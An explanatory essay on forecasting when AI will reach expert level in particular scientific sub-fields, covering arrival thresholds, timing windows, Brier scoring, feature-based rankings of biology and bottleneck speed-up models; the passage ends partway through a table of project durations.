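# Forecasting when AI will match human experts, one scientific field at a time

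## What it means to forecast expert-level AI in one scientific field

Forecasting expert-level AI in a scientific field means estimating when AI systems will do that field's research as well as its trained researchers do, and assigning probabilities to the possible dates. Governments, funders and universities can use these estimates because they decide years ahead which laboratories to build and which skills to teach. Forecasters draw on test scores, surveys, publication counts and past cases, but they must first define what would count as matching the experts for this evidence to be useful.

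Public predictions often give one date for all fields. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people, was "probably 3–5 years away". Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of two to three years for "powerful capabilities". *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, includes both statements. It takes the possibility seriously, but also finds that AI is strongest at coding, cybersecurity and mathematics and further from human level in most other domains, so a chemist learns little from a single date that averages over all of them.

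Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, treats software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction separately. Epoch expected software engineering to have changed dramatically by 2030, but expected few if any of the drugs on sale by then to have benefited from the AI tools that existed when it wrote. This difference is partly due to the time clinical trials take, which doesn't depend on how good the AI is at chemistry. So a forecaster also has to say whether the date is for an ability or for its effects in the world.

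Forecasts of this kind are still rare. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes projections outside software engineering as scarce. It also calls AI capabilities "jagged", meaning strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones.

### Dividing a science into sub-fields

Biology is too broad for a single forecast date because its research tasks differ in the data they use and in how results are checked. A sub-field is a part of a discipline whose research tasks share the same kind of data and the same way of checking results. Protein structure prediction is a sub-field of biology in which researchers predict a protein's shape on a computer and compare it with a laboratory measurement. Meadow restoration would be another, in which a researcher might wait three summers to see whether a seed mixture restores a meadow.

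Researchers who study AI's use in science already work at about this scale. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) sort survey answers, AI models and 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini by scientific task, across the subfields of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. These subfields match the definition above only roughly, because OpenAlex groups papers by topic. Others divide research more finely. In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026) asks which biological tasks AI might speed up ten or a hundred times, and suggests that it would speed up designing novel experiments and reaching conceptual understanding only a little.

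Scientific sub-fields differ in ways that matter to a forecaster. Epoch AI explains its contrast between software and drug research by noting that software has shorter cycles of trial and correction, needs no laboratory experiments, and has a large stock of training data, and that it is easy to check whether a program roughly works.

Data abundance is how much usable, recorded material a sub-field offers for training an AI system. Astronomy has a lot of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, lists one 2025 dataset with about 100 terabytes of observations. The definition excludes failed experiments recorded only in a researcher's notebook.

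Feedback speed is how long it takes to learn whether an attempted answer or experiment was right. Checkability is how cheaply and reliably someone can judge a proposed result, however hard it was to find. The two are easily confused because mathematics does well on both. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that in mathematics and program search a computer can verify a candidate solution at negligible cost, often at once, while each biomedical test is "slow, costly, and partially informative". A faster test would improve feedback speed, but its cost and partial information would still limit checkability.

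Checking AI's work takes time even when no experiment is involved. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites a survey by Codreanu and colleagues in which 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) ranks validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question the new systems raise for policymakers and science funders.

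The last distinction is between desk-based work, which is research done wholly on a computer or on paper, and bench work, which involves handling physical material. Many sub-fields include both, and a forecast for desk-based work does not apply to bench work.

### Four things that "expert level" can mean

An arrival threshold is the stated achievement that counts as AI reaching expert level in a sub-field. The four options are a test, a task, a result and the whole research process.

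AI meets the test threshold when it beats experts on a written test. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of science questions that people with doctorates in the subject can mostly answer, but that mostly defeat outsiders even with half an hour of web searching. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's models went from little better than guessing in 2023, with GPT-4, to 70% in 2024, with o1, which is about the same as the doctorate holders' score.

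That comparison needs a human baseline, which is the measured score or working time of specified kinds of people on the same tasks. These baselines deserve more scrutiny than they get. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets human and AI scores side by side for several benchmarks, and its notes show how much the human figures differ in kind. The doctors in a diagnosis comparison were generalists working without search tools. For household robotics, nobody measured a human score, and the figure is 100% because people routinely do such tasks. On ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, Stanford HAI reports in one passage that the best models beat the average of the human chemists, and in another that they beat the best of the chemists. A forecaster has to choose which of these two thresholds to predict.

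The same problem arises when AI competes with an older method instead of a person. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) finds that AI's gains vary across disciplines, depending partly on whether AI replaces scientific computing or traditional statistics. A field that used to run heavy computations will therefore show more cases in which AI cuts costs, whether or not its problems suit AI especially well.

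To meet the task threshold, an AI system has to complete work as long as an expert's assignments, which last hours, days or weeks. Scores drop sharply as tasks get closer to that. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading AI models on two sets of problems across physics, chemistry and biology. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 77% on olympiad-style problems written by former medallists and national coaches, and 25% on research sub-tasks written by working scientists. A sub-task is still shorter than a real assignment, so even a high score on the second set would not show that a model meets the task threshold. Stanford HAI reports that leading models score less than 20% on ReplicationBench, which requires AI systems to reproduce entire astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, a benchmark of research questions, the best agent scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5%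 for experts with doctorates. These scores are from 2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced. A trial that gives beginners an AI assistant at the laboratory bench doesn't test this threshold, because beginners can improve without becoming experts.

AI meets the result threshold when it produces new findings that experts accept, with people still directing the work. Acceptance doesn't show that a finding is useful or important. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse that identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. *Nature* published the work, but clinical trials take years to show whether a treatment helps patients. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* summarises a guest post on Anthropic's site by the physicist Matthew Schwartz, who worked with Anthropic's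 Claude on 36 manuscripts across 18 fields in three months. The results were often technically correct but unremarkable until experts steered them. An ecologist told him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped him turn it into a better model.

The whole-process threshold, at which AI carries out the field's research without people, is the most demanding. The closest evidence is a single paper, which falls far short of showing that AI can run a field's research. An "AI scientist" built by Sakana AI, a Tokyo research group, produced the paper, and it passed the first round of peer review for a leading AI conference. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that more than two-thirds of human papers passed the same round. According to Stanford HAI, the paper was accepted at a conference workshop.

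AI systems can reach these thresholds in a different order. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, produced results that earned a share of a Nobel Prize, even though it cannot answer written exam questions.

### One invented sub-field, four dates

Pigment ageing is an imaginary sub-field whose researchers predict how paints fade and test their predictions on painted panels outdoors. Data is abundant, with forty years of recorded measurements. Feedback is slow, because a panel has to hang in the sun for eighteen months. Checkability is excellent, because a cheap colour meter then gives a reliable answer in seconds. Suppose history then runs as follows.

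| Threshold | What happens in pigment ageing | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Test | An AI system outscores thirty pigment chemists on a written examination | 2027 |
| Task | An AI system turns raw measurements into a two-week analysis that referees rate as highly as a chemist's | 2029 |
| Result | Under a chemist's direction, an AI system proposes a new stabiliser; the panels keep their colour and specialists accept the finding | 2031 |
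| Whole research process | AI systems and robots choose the questions, paint the panels, read them and publish, without people | 2044 |

The dates in the top and bottom rows are seventeen years apart. Suppose someone had forecast in 2026 that "AI will reach expert level in pigment ageing by 2030." She would have been right about the test and the task, off by a year on the result, and badly wrong about the whole process. Nobody could score her forecast, because she didn't say which row she meant. In 2030 she could correctly point to the examination as evidence that she was right, and her critics could just as correctly point to the chemists still painting panels as evidence that she was wrong.

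### Timing windows and questions that can be settled

Even with a threshold, a single year is a poor forecast because it leaves out how sure the forecaster is. A timing window is a range of dates, each with the probability that AI will reach the threshold by then, usually 10%, 50% and 90%. For the result threshold in pigment ageing, a window might give a 10% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 90% by the end of 2045. The remaining 10% is the chance that AI reaches the threshold after 2045 or never does.

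This window is lopsided, with four years between its first two dates and thirteen between the last two. That is reasonable here because a result needs eighteen months of sunlight, which limits how early it can come, and has no latest possible date. Someone who thinks the chance of "never" exceeds 10% should not give a 90% date.

Each date in a window amounts to a yes-or-no question, and the question has to name what will settle it. A real sub-field, computational astrophysics, could have this one, at the task threshold:

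> Will an AI system released by 31 December 2027 score 80% or more on ReplicationBench? The 2028 edition of the *AI Index Report* will determine the answer. If that edition gives no ReplicationBench score, or does not appear by 31 December 2028, the question is void.

The 80% figure is the question-writer's opinion of what expert work looks like. Astrophysicists may well dispute it, but they can do so now, before anyone knows the answer. The lapse rule is important because without it, AI would be counted as having failed if nobody ran the benchmark.

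A forecast with a number and a date is also useful because it can be shown to be wrong. The 80,000 Hours article quotes its author's August 2025 forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The article reports that AI had saturated the benchmark by September 2026, so the forecast was far too low. But the forecast as quoted includes no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the author had thought such fast progress unlikely or nearly impossible.

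### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures that difference. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 40% scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so that is a useful baseline to beat.

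Squaring the gap rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 40%, stating 40% gives an average score of 0.24, and stating 10% gives 0.33.

The same arithmetic can score a whole timing window. Pigment ageing reached the result threshold in 2031. The window above gave a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2045, so its scores are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.09. A second forecaster who gave the same three dates 2%, 10% and 60% averages 0.32, with most of the error coming from the 2032 forecast.

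One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Telling skill from luck takes many resolved questions. A question resolves "yes" as soon as AI matches the experts, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline. Any early tally of long-range questions will therefore include the fields where AI matched experts quickly and leave out those where it hasn't yet.

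Superforecasters are generalists who have forecast accurately on many such questions. They often disagree with specialists. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median forecast was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, the specialists' forecast will score 0.64 if this happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, while the superforecasters' will score 0.85 or 0.01.

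### Where the sciences stand in late 2026

In late 2026, AI progress varies widely between scientific fields. In mathematics, the best systems went from solving a few of the unpublished research problems in a project called First Proof in February to nine out of ten in October, according to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son's generation thrive?*. Progress in experimental biology and drug discovery has not accelerated nearly as much. Hall reported in September that about 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These percentages are uncertain because the sample came from online panels and may contain too many heavy users of AI. Robots have not yet removed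 the bottleneck in physical experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are "mostly some chemistry experiments", and that work with animals is much harder.

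## Theory: the features of a field that are said to set the order

A forecaster who predicts a separate date for each science needs a reason to put one sub-field before another. Forecasters usually cite features that make a task easier for AI, such as plentiful data or quick results. Economists have listed such features to estimate which jobs computers might take over, and AI researchers have listed them to choose which problems to attempt. The lists overlap a good deal, although they were not written to rank scientific sub-fields.

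### A measurable goal

Most of these authors rank a clear measure of success among the most important features. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated how many American jobs computers could take over, and argued that computers do well once people can specify a problem, so that the criteria for success are "quantifiable and can readily be evaluated". Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, writing in *Science* in 2017, also said that clear feedback and digital data make a task suitable for machine learning.

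Demis Hassabis has three conditions for a scientific problem that AI can help solve: it has too many possible answers to try one by one, its goal is clear enough to train a model on, and researchers have enough data or can simulate it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) set these out in an economics chapter called *AI in Science*, the same title as the survey by Codreanu and colleagues. A clear goal and enough data make a problem easier for AI. A huge number of possible answers only makes AI worth using, since an ordinary program can search a small set.

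The boldest claim is by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He looks for five properties:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- someone can check a solution in seconds;
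- they can check many solutions at once;
- the check closely tracks how good the solution really is;
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Checking in seconds concerns feedback speed, and the other four properties concern checkability. All five matter because of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries many answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A fast checker allows a very large number of rounds. Wei's counterexample is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a population. A system that had to learn from such tests would learn very little.

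Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he acknowledges, benchmarks that are hard to check tend not to become popular. Testing the law would require scores on a fair number of hard-to-check tasks, which researchers lack. The law is also hard to disprove because it covers only "solvable" tasks, and its defenders can call any task that AI fails to solve unsolvable. Although Wei describes the relationship as proportional, he gives no units for ease or verifiability, so the law can at most rank tasks.

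### Data, recorded or simulated

Wei does not list data as a separate condition, presumably because a system with a good checker can produce its own practice material. Frey and Osborne gave data a much larger role. They pointed out that engineers need samples in many styles to measure how well a program reads handwriting, and that United Nations documents, which experts translate into six languages, let Google compare its translation programs. They concluded that, with enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task that did not run into one of three bottlenecks.

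Agrawal, McHale and Oettl apply a similar idea to science. They expect larger gains in fields with abundant data, where much of the work is filling gaps between known cases, and slower gains in theoretical physics, where a new theory may have no data behind it. They also note that machine learning research moves quickly because researchers can run new code almost immediately.

Data can vary as much within a discipline as between disciplines. *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) contrasts collider physics with the study of atoms and materials. At the Large Hadron Collider, up to 30 million proton collisions occur in the detectors each second, under nearly identical conditions. Materials researchers also have plenty of data, but it comes from dozens of techniques, in different formats, and no two instruments measure quite the same thing.

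### What intelligence cannot speed up

Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks were perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Perception and manipulation matter most for bench work. Robots in 2013 had trouble handling irregular objects in cluttered spaces, and detecting and correcting mistakes such as dropping something. Frey and Osborne thought engineers were unlikely to solve this fully within "the next decade or two", but that people could sometimes avoid the problem by simplifying the task. The warehouse company Kiva Systems, for example, stuck bar codes on the floor so that its robots could always determine their location. A laboratory simplifies a robot arm's task in a similar way when it uses identical plates in fixed positions.

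In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) asks what would still slow science down if intelligence were plentiful. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reprints the central passage, which compares intelligence to an air force's pilots, since hiring more of them doesn't help much once the planes run out. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists five limiting factors: experiments take real time, some problems need data that nobody has yet, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws set hard limits.

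These factors may be less fixed than they sound. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the essay asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. Some are harder to get around than others. A cleverer researcher might shorten a drug trial by finding an early sign in the blood that predicts the drug's effect, but a trial that measures how patients are doing after five years must still run for at least five years.

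The lists agree on the importance of data and a clear measure of success, and those that cover the physical world agree that it slows progress. They differ on originality, which Frey and Osborne treated as an obstacle. Wei doesn't mention it, because a system can make up for a lack of insight by guessing and checking on a huge scale. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes programs, scores them automatically and improves the best ones. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, reports that on more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best-known solution in 75% of cases and found a better one in 20%. Kohli runs Google DeepMind's science programme, so he is describing his own team's work.

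Frey and Osborne thought that producing novelty was not particularly difficult, and that the main obstacle was stating clearly enough what makes a new idea valuable. AlphaEvolve's users can do this for a goal such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven others, but an ecologist can't do it when choosing what to study next.

### A map of biology

The features give a rough order for the sub-fields of biology. The table below illustrates this with ratings based on judgement rather than measurement. Each feature gets a 3 if it favours AI, a 1 if it hinders AI and a 2 if it falls between. For physical steps, a 3 means that the work has none. The table includes answering protocol questions, such as why a step in a procedure failed, to separate knowing about bench work from doing it, although this is hardly a sub-field of research.

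| Part of biology | Data | Feedback speed | Checkability | Physical steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure prediction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Genome data analysis | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Answering protocol questions | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Cell culture | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Clinical trials | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Protein structure prediction gets the top rating on every feature. Kohli describes it as having "all the right ingredients": a vast number of possible shapes, a goal that researchers can measure down to the atom, and decades of laboratory results to train on. The 3 for feedback speed depends on those stored results, because a program can immediately compare its prediction with a known shape. Determining the shape of a protein that nobody has measured can take years of laboratory work and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

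Genome data analysis includes predicting what a change in DNA will do. Sequences are abundant, and researchers can test a program on variants whose effects they already know. Kohli's team did this with AlphaMissense, which predicts whether swapping one amino acid in a protein is harmless or causes disease. But learning the effect of a variant that nobody has studied may take laboratory work or years of patient records, which slows feedback and makes predictions harder to check.

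Protocol questions are quick to mark with an answer key, but the key records only what experts believe. Somebody has to carry out the procedure to learn whether the advice works. Laboratories publish their methods but seldom their failures, so the score for data is 2.

Cell culture means growing living cells in dishes or flasks. The cells take days or weeks to respond, and a person has to feed, move and inspect them. Contamination is easy to see, but its cause may be hard to see. Few laboratories record the small movements that distinguish a careful worker from a careless one.

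Clinical trials have extensive records, but each new one takes years and requires staff to treat patients. Their checkability rating of 1 is the most debatable in the table, because a large randomised trial is one of the most reliable tests in medicine but also one of the most expensive. The rating is based on the expense. A rating of 2 would tie clinical trials with cell culture.

The totals give every feature equal weight, and none of the lists includes a reason for this. If data counts double, genome analysis moves ahead of protocol questions, 13 to 12, and clinical trials tie with cell culture. Doubling feedback speed instead puts protocol questions ahead of genome analysis by the same score and widens cell culture's lead over clinical trials.

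Adding up the ratings may be a mistake, because Hassabis's conditions are requirements, and plenty of data would not make up for a goal that nobody can measure. Scoring each row by its lowest rating instead gives protein structure prediction a 3, genome analysis and protocol questions a 2, and cell culture and clinical trials a 1. Every method tried here puts these three groups in the same order, so that order deserves more trust than the order within each group. The grouping also requires less theory than the table suggests, because knowing only which work is desk-based would have been enough to find the largest gap.

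The fact that protein structure prediction ranks first is not evidence for the method, because the ratings were made after AlphaFold's success. The order also assumes the same arrival threshold for every row, in this case the task threshold.

### An earlier ranking of scientific jobs

Frey and Osborne's ranking is a better test because they published it in 2013, before most of the results. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they went through 70 occupations and marked whether the best equipment of the time, given enough data, could do every task in the job. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine ratings in a US Department of Labor database, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, and Frey and Osborne suggested reading these probabilities as a "rough timeline",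 with the most likely jobs automated first.

| Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Medical scientists | 0.5% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% |
| Chemists | 10% |
| Biological technicians | 30% |
| Medical and clinical laboratory technicians | 47% |
| Chemical technicians | 57% |

As a timeline for research skills, this looks backwards, because AI has advanced much further in mathematics than in bench work. Frey and Osborne were forecasting whole jobs, though, and the "decade or two" they had in mind for the riskiest ones lasts until 2033. Computers have replaced neither mathematicians nor chemical technicians. But a university that had used the table in 2013 to decide which scientific skills AI would affect first would have prepared for the wrong ones.

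Frey and Osborne trained the model on half of their labels and tested it on the rest. It scored almost 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This showed that their judgements were consistent, but not that they were right, because the test treated their own opinions as the correct answers.

Their general principle has held up better than their ranking. Success in mathematics is often easy to evaluate, so the principle alone would have put mathematicians high on the list. But the model had inputs for originality and dexterity and none for how easily someone can check the work. It also learned from labels that marked jobs needing original thought as safe.

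### Epoch's objection

Erdil (2025) makes a more general criticism in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by Epoch AI. He argues that forecasters keep assuming that future AI will be a better version of the AI they know. For example, he quotes Frey and Osborne's statement that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write suitable rules for every contingency. Deep learning proved this wrong, since language models now do many tasks that nobody has written rules for. He also cites economists who described AI as "prediction machines" in the 2010s because the best systems of the time were good at prediction. Finally, he reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

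The criticism of Frey and Osborne is partly unfair. In the pages after the sentence Erdil quotes, they argue that computers were already moving beyond tasks with explicit rules to any task with enough data. They were wrong about scientific work because they expected originality to hold AI back more than it has.

His other example applies directly to the theory of AI in science. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl still describe AI as a set of prediction machines that help people search, and they explicitly assume that human judgement will remain indispensable in some parts of science for about ten years. Because this is an assumption, their chapter is not evidence that AI will match experts last in the fields that depend on judgement.

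Erdil still uses features for some forecasts. For tasks that AI can already do to some degree, he thinks past trends are often the better guide to the rate of progress. For tasks that it can't do at all, he prefers to reason from how hard they are, using factors such as how much training data exists and how many resources it takes to check an answer. The map of biology includes both factors. He also compares AI with the human brain. Evolution had far longer to improve sight and movement than scientific reasoning, so people are probably less efficient at science, and it should be easier for AI to match them there than in handling objects. This argument also puts desk-based work first, but for a different reason.

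It is unclear whether checkability matters because of the tasks themselves or because of how AI is currently trained. Wei's law depends on reinforcement learning, which he says "finally works in a general sense". If a later method could learn well from a few slow and noisy results, as good scientists do, checkability would matter much less, and Wei's law would be another example of the error Erdil describes. Feedback speed would lose less of its importance, at least for new findings, because no training method can make cells divide faster.

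### How a sub-field's ratings can change

Even if the features are the right ones, people can improve a sub-field's ratings. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that a good set of test cases lets a programmer check code without reading through it. In both cases, somebody does work in advance that makes every later attempt easier to check.

A simulator does the same for data. Gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes, are too rare to supply millions of recorded examples. Smidt describes a detection system called Aframe, which researchers trained on millions of simulated signals mixed with real detector noise. It now finds signals within seconds of their arrival, about as well as the traditional method and with less computing.

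Mathematicians can use a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned with a checker called Lean, for which people had written few proofs. Kohli explains that his team trained a language model to translate ordinary problems into Lean. AlphaProof then attempted millions of them, and each proof that passed the checker became training data, so a sub-field with excellent checkability but little data came to have plenty of data.

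A simulator can't provide the same certainty, because its assumptions can be wrong. Materials scientists often calculate a material's properties with density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics. Smidt notes that its standard versions underestimate band gaps, the energies that help determine whether a material conducts electricity. A model trained on these calculations can learn the error too. Collider physicists face the same risk and keep testing their models against real collisions.

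Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe how scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that searched for porous crystals able to capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics then pointed to problems with how well the proposed crystals would bind the gas. One of the scientists replied that the team had not set out to identify new materials conclusively. The simulations gave quick feedback on the calculation, but how well the crystals bind the gas still had to be tested in the laboratory.

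The effect on the map could be large. Suppose biologists built a simulator of living cells that was good enough to replace most culture experiments. Cell culture's ratings for data, feedback speed and physical steps would all rise to 3, and its total would go from 6 to 11, ahead of genome analysis. But if the simulator was wrong about how cells respond to a drug, AI would learn the same error, and biologists would discover it by growing real cells.

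### Slow feedback holds back human experts too

AI can match experts more easily in fields where the experts are not very good. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on when to trust experts. Kahneman and Klein (2009) found that an expert's intuition is valid when the subject has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Shanteau (1992) found expertise strongest where people can break a problem into parts, check answers against a standard and get regular feedback. Tetlock (2005) found that expertise breaks down in long-range political prediction. Goldfarb and several co-authors work for a company that builds AI evaluations from expert judgement, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate that judgement's weaknesses.

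These are nearly the same conditions that make a task easy for AI to learn. Slow feedback in a sub-field therefore pushes a forecast later, because AI learns slowly there, but also earlier, because the people it has to match learned slowly too. For example, someone who chooses which drug candidates to send into clinical trials may see only a few final results in her career, each years after her decision, so AI doesn't need to be good at making these choices to match her.

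Expert performance can be very easy to match. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Meehl (1954) and later reviews, which found that simple mechanical rules often beat the unstructured judgement of clinicians. Such a rule requires only a record of past cases and their outcomes, not intelligence. Where those records exist, as they do for clinical trials, the point at which AI matches specialists at choosing candidates might come earlier than the bottom row of the map suggests.

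When experts perform poorly, AI can more easily reach only the thresholds that compare it with people. At the result threshold, the drug also has to work, and the drug's effect on patients doesn't depend on how well specialists guess. Slow feedback delays the evidence that AI has surpassed specialists. If an AI system became better than specialists at choosing drug candidates in 2027, the trials that proved it might not finish until the 2030s.

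### An order without dates

Forecasters can't derive a year from any of these features. Protein structure prediction had a clear goal and a growing stock of data for decades while scientists failed to solve it. The first AlphaFold led its field in 2018 but was too inaccurate to be useful, and its successor essentially solved the problem in 2020. DeepMind rebuilt the system in those two years, while the sub-field's features barely changed. A forecaster who knew the features of every sub-field perfectly could have ranked protein structure first in biology and still been wrong about the date by decades.

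People who accept the same limits also disagree widely about timing. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl quote Amodei, who predicts that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 once powerful AI exists, even though his essay explains what would limit that progress. They also quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will change the process of science on a large scale within ten years.

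Erdil estimates the probability that learning algorithms as good as the brain's will be found by 2030. He assumes that finding them will take a total amount of computing somewhere between what people have already used, which he puts at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. He treats every power of ten in that range as equally likely, and expects the total used to grow a thousandfold, or three powers of ten, by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, fifteen powers of ten remain, so the chance of reaching the right amount by then is 3/15, or 20%. Starting from 10²⁶, it is 3/19, or about 16%. He halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because better hardware budgets can compensate for worse algorithms.

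The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If evolution's search had needed only 10³⁶ operations, the same method would give 3/6, or 50%, before any adjustment. The calculation also treats human-level AI as a single event, so it gives the same probability for genome analysis as for planning a clinical trial.

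## Theory: models that look for the slowest step

Ranking fields by their features doesn't give dates, so a second theoretical approach starts with how researchers spend their time. The forecaster divides a typical project into steps, estimates how much faster AI would make each one, and adds up the time that remains. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) writes that AI's effect on any field depends mainly on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

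The arithmetic is that of Amdahl's law. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl showed that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share, so the rest of the program limits the whole. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI agents. For a research project, it becomes:

> overall speed-up = 1 / (sum of each step's share of time ÷ that step's speed-up)

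Each step's share of the time is measured before AI is used. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design, in which engineers spend a fifth of their time generating a design and AI does this 20 times faster. The whole job then goes only 1.235 times faster, and even instant generation would make it no more than 1.25 times faster.

Suppose that half of a project's time goes on cognitive work, such as reading and analysis, which AI makes 100 times faster. The other half goes on physical work, which becomes 25 times faster. The project then takes 0.5/100 + 0.5/25 = 0.025 of its original time, so it goes 40 times faster. Now suppose that 10% of the original time is waiting that nobody can shorten, for example while cells grow, and that the rest is split evenly between cognitive and physical work. The project then takes 0.45/100 + 0.45/25 + 0.10 = 0.1225 of its original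 time, so the speed-up falls to about 8 times.

Waiting took up a tenth of the original project but takes up about four-fifths of the faster one. If AI did the cognitive work 1,000 times faster rather than 100, the overall speedup would rise only from 8.2 times to 8.4. Halving the waiting instead would raise it to 13.8. In pigment ageing, the imaginary sub-field in which a painted panel has to hang outdoors for eighteen months, a two-year project could never be sped up more than 1.33 times.

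### Where "100 times" and "25 times" come from

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) chose those two speed-ups as upper bounds for highly advanced future systems. They divided a biomedical project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication, and classed only running experiments as physical. They then searched for recent studies that reported how much AI or automation had sped up a task, and took 20 figures from 16 publications.

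Most of the figures fell into two groups. The low ones were under 3 times, and Hebenstreit and colleagues settled on 2 times as what current AI could deliver for both cognitive and physical tasks. The high ones were above 50 times for cognitive tasks and above 10 times for physical tasks. From these they chose 100 times and 25 times, which they considered conservative.

The evidence for 100 is thin, because the high cognitive group contains only three figures. One compares the 8 minutes that PaperQA2, an AI system, takes to write a Wikipedia-style article with the 10 to 40 hours that Wikipedia editors said they spent on articles. Another compares a 5-minute AI analysis of gene activity with the 10 to 12 hours that two university facilities gave for such work, one of them on its pricing page. Nobody timed people and AI on the same job in either case.

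The high physical group has eight figures, but two are projections, one is a company's claim about its own automated laboratory, and one is an anecdote about a PhD student who repeated years of work in a week. Even good measurements can mislead. A robot chemist carried out 688 experiments in 8 days, handling 16 samples at a time, where a person would have needed about half a day for each experiment. The robot's output was roughly 40 times a person's, but no single experiment became 40 times shorter, so a researcher who needs the result of one experiment before designing the next would gain much less.

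Most of the formula's inputs are therefore judgements rather than measurements. Someone has to assume that a speed-up on one well-chosen task will hold for a whole class of work, and interviews with scientists suggest that it often won't. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of scientists who do hands-on work, found that their needs varied too much between situations for AI to easily make the work routine.

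### A three-year project

Hebenstreit and colleagues applied their figures to a hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, 3 of which are biological waiting that nothing can shorten. The table gives the project's length in months.

| | Physical work unchanged | Physical work 2 times faster | Physical work 25 times faster |
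|---|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive work unchanged** | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| **Cognitive work 2 times faster** | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
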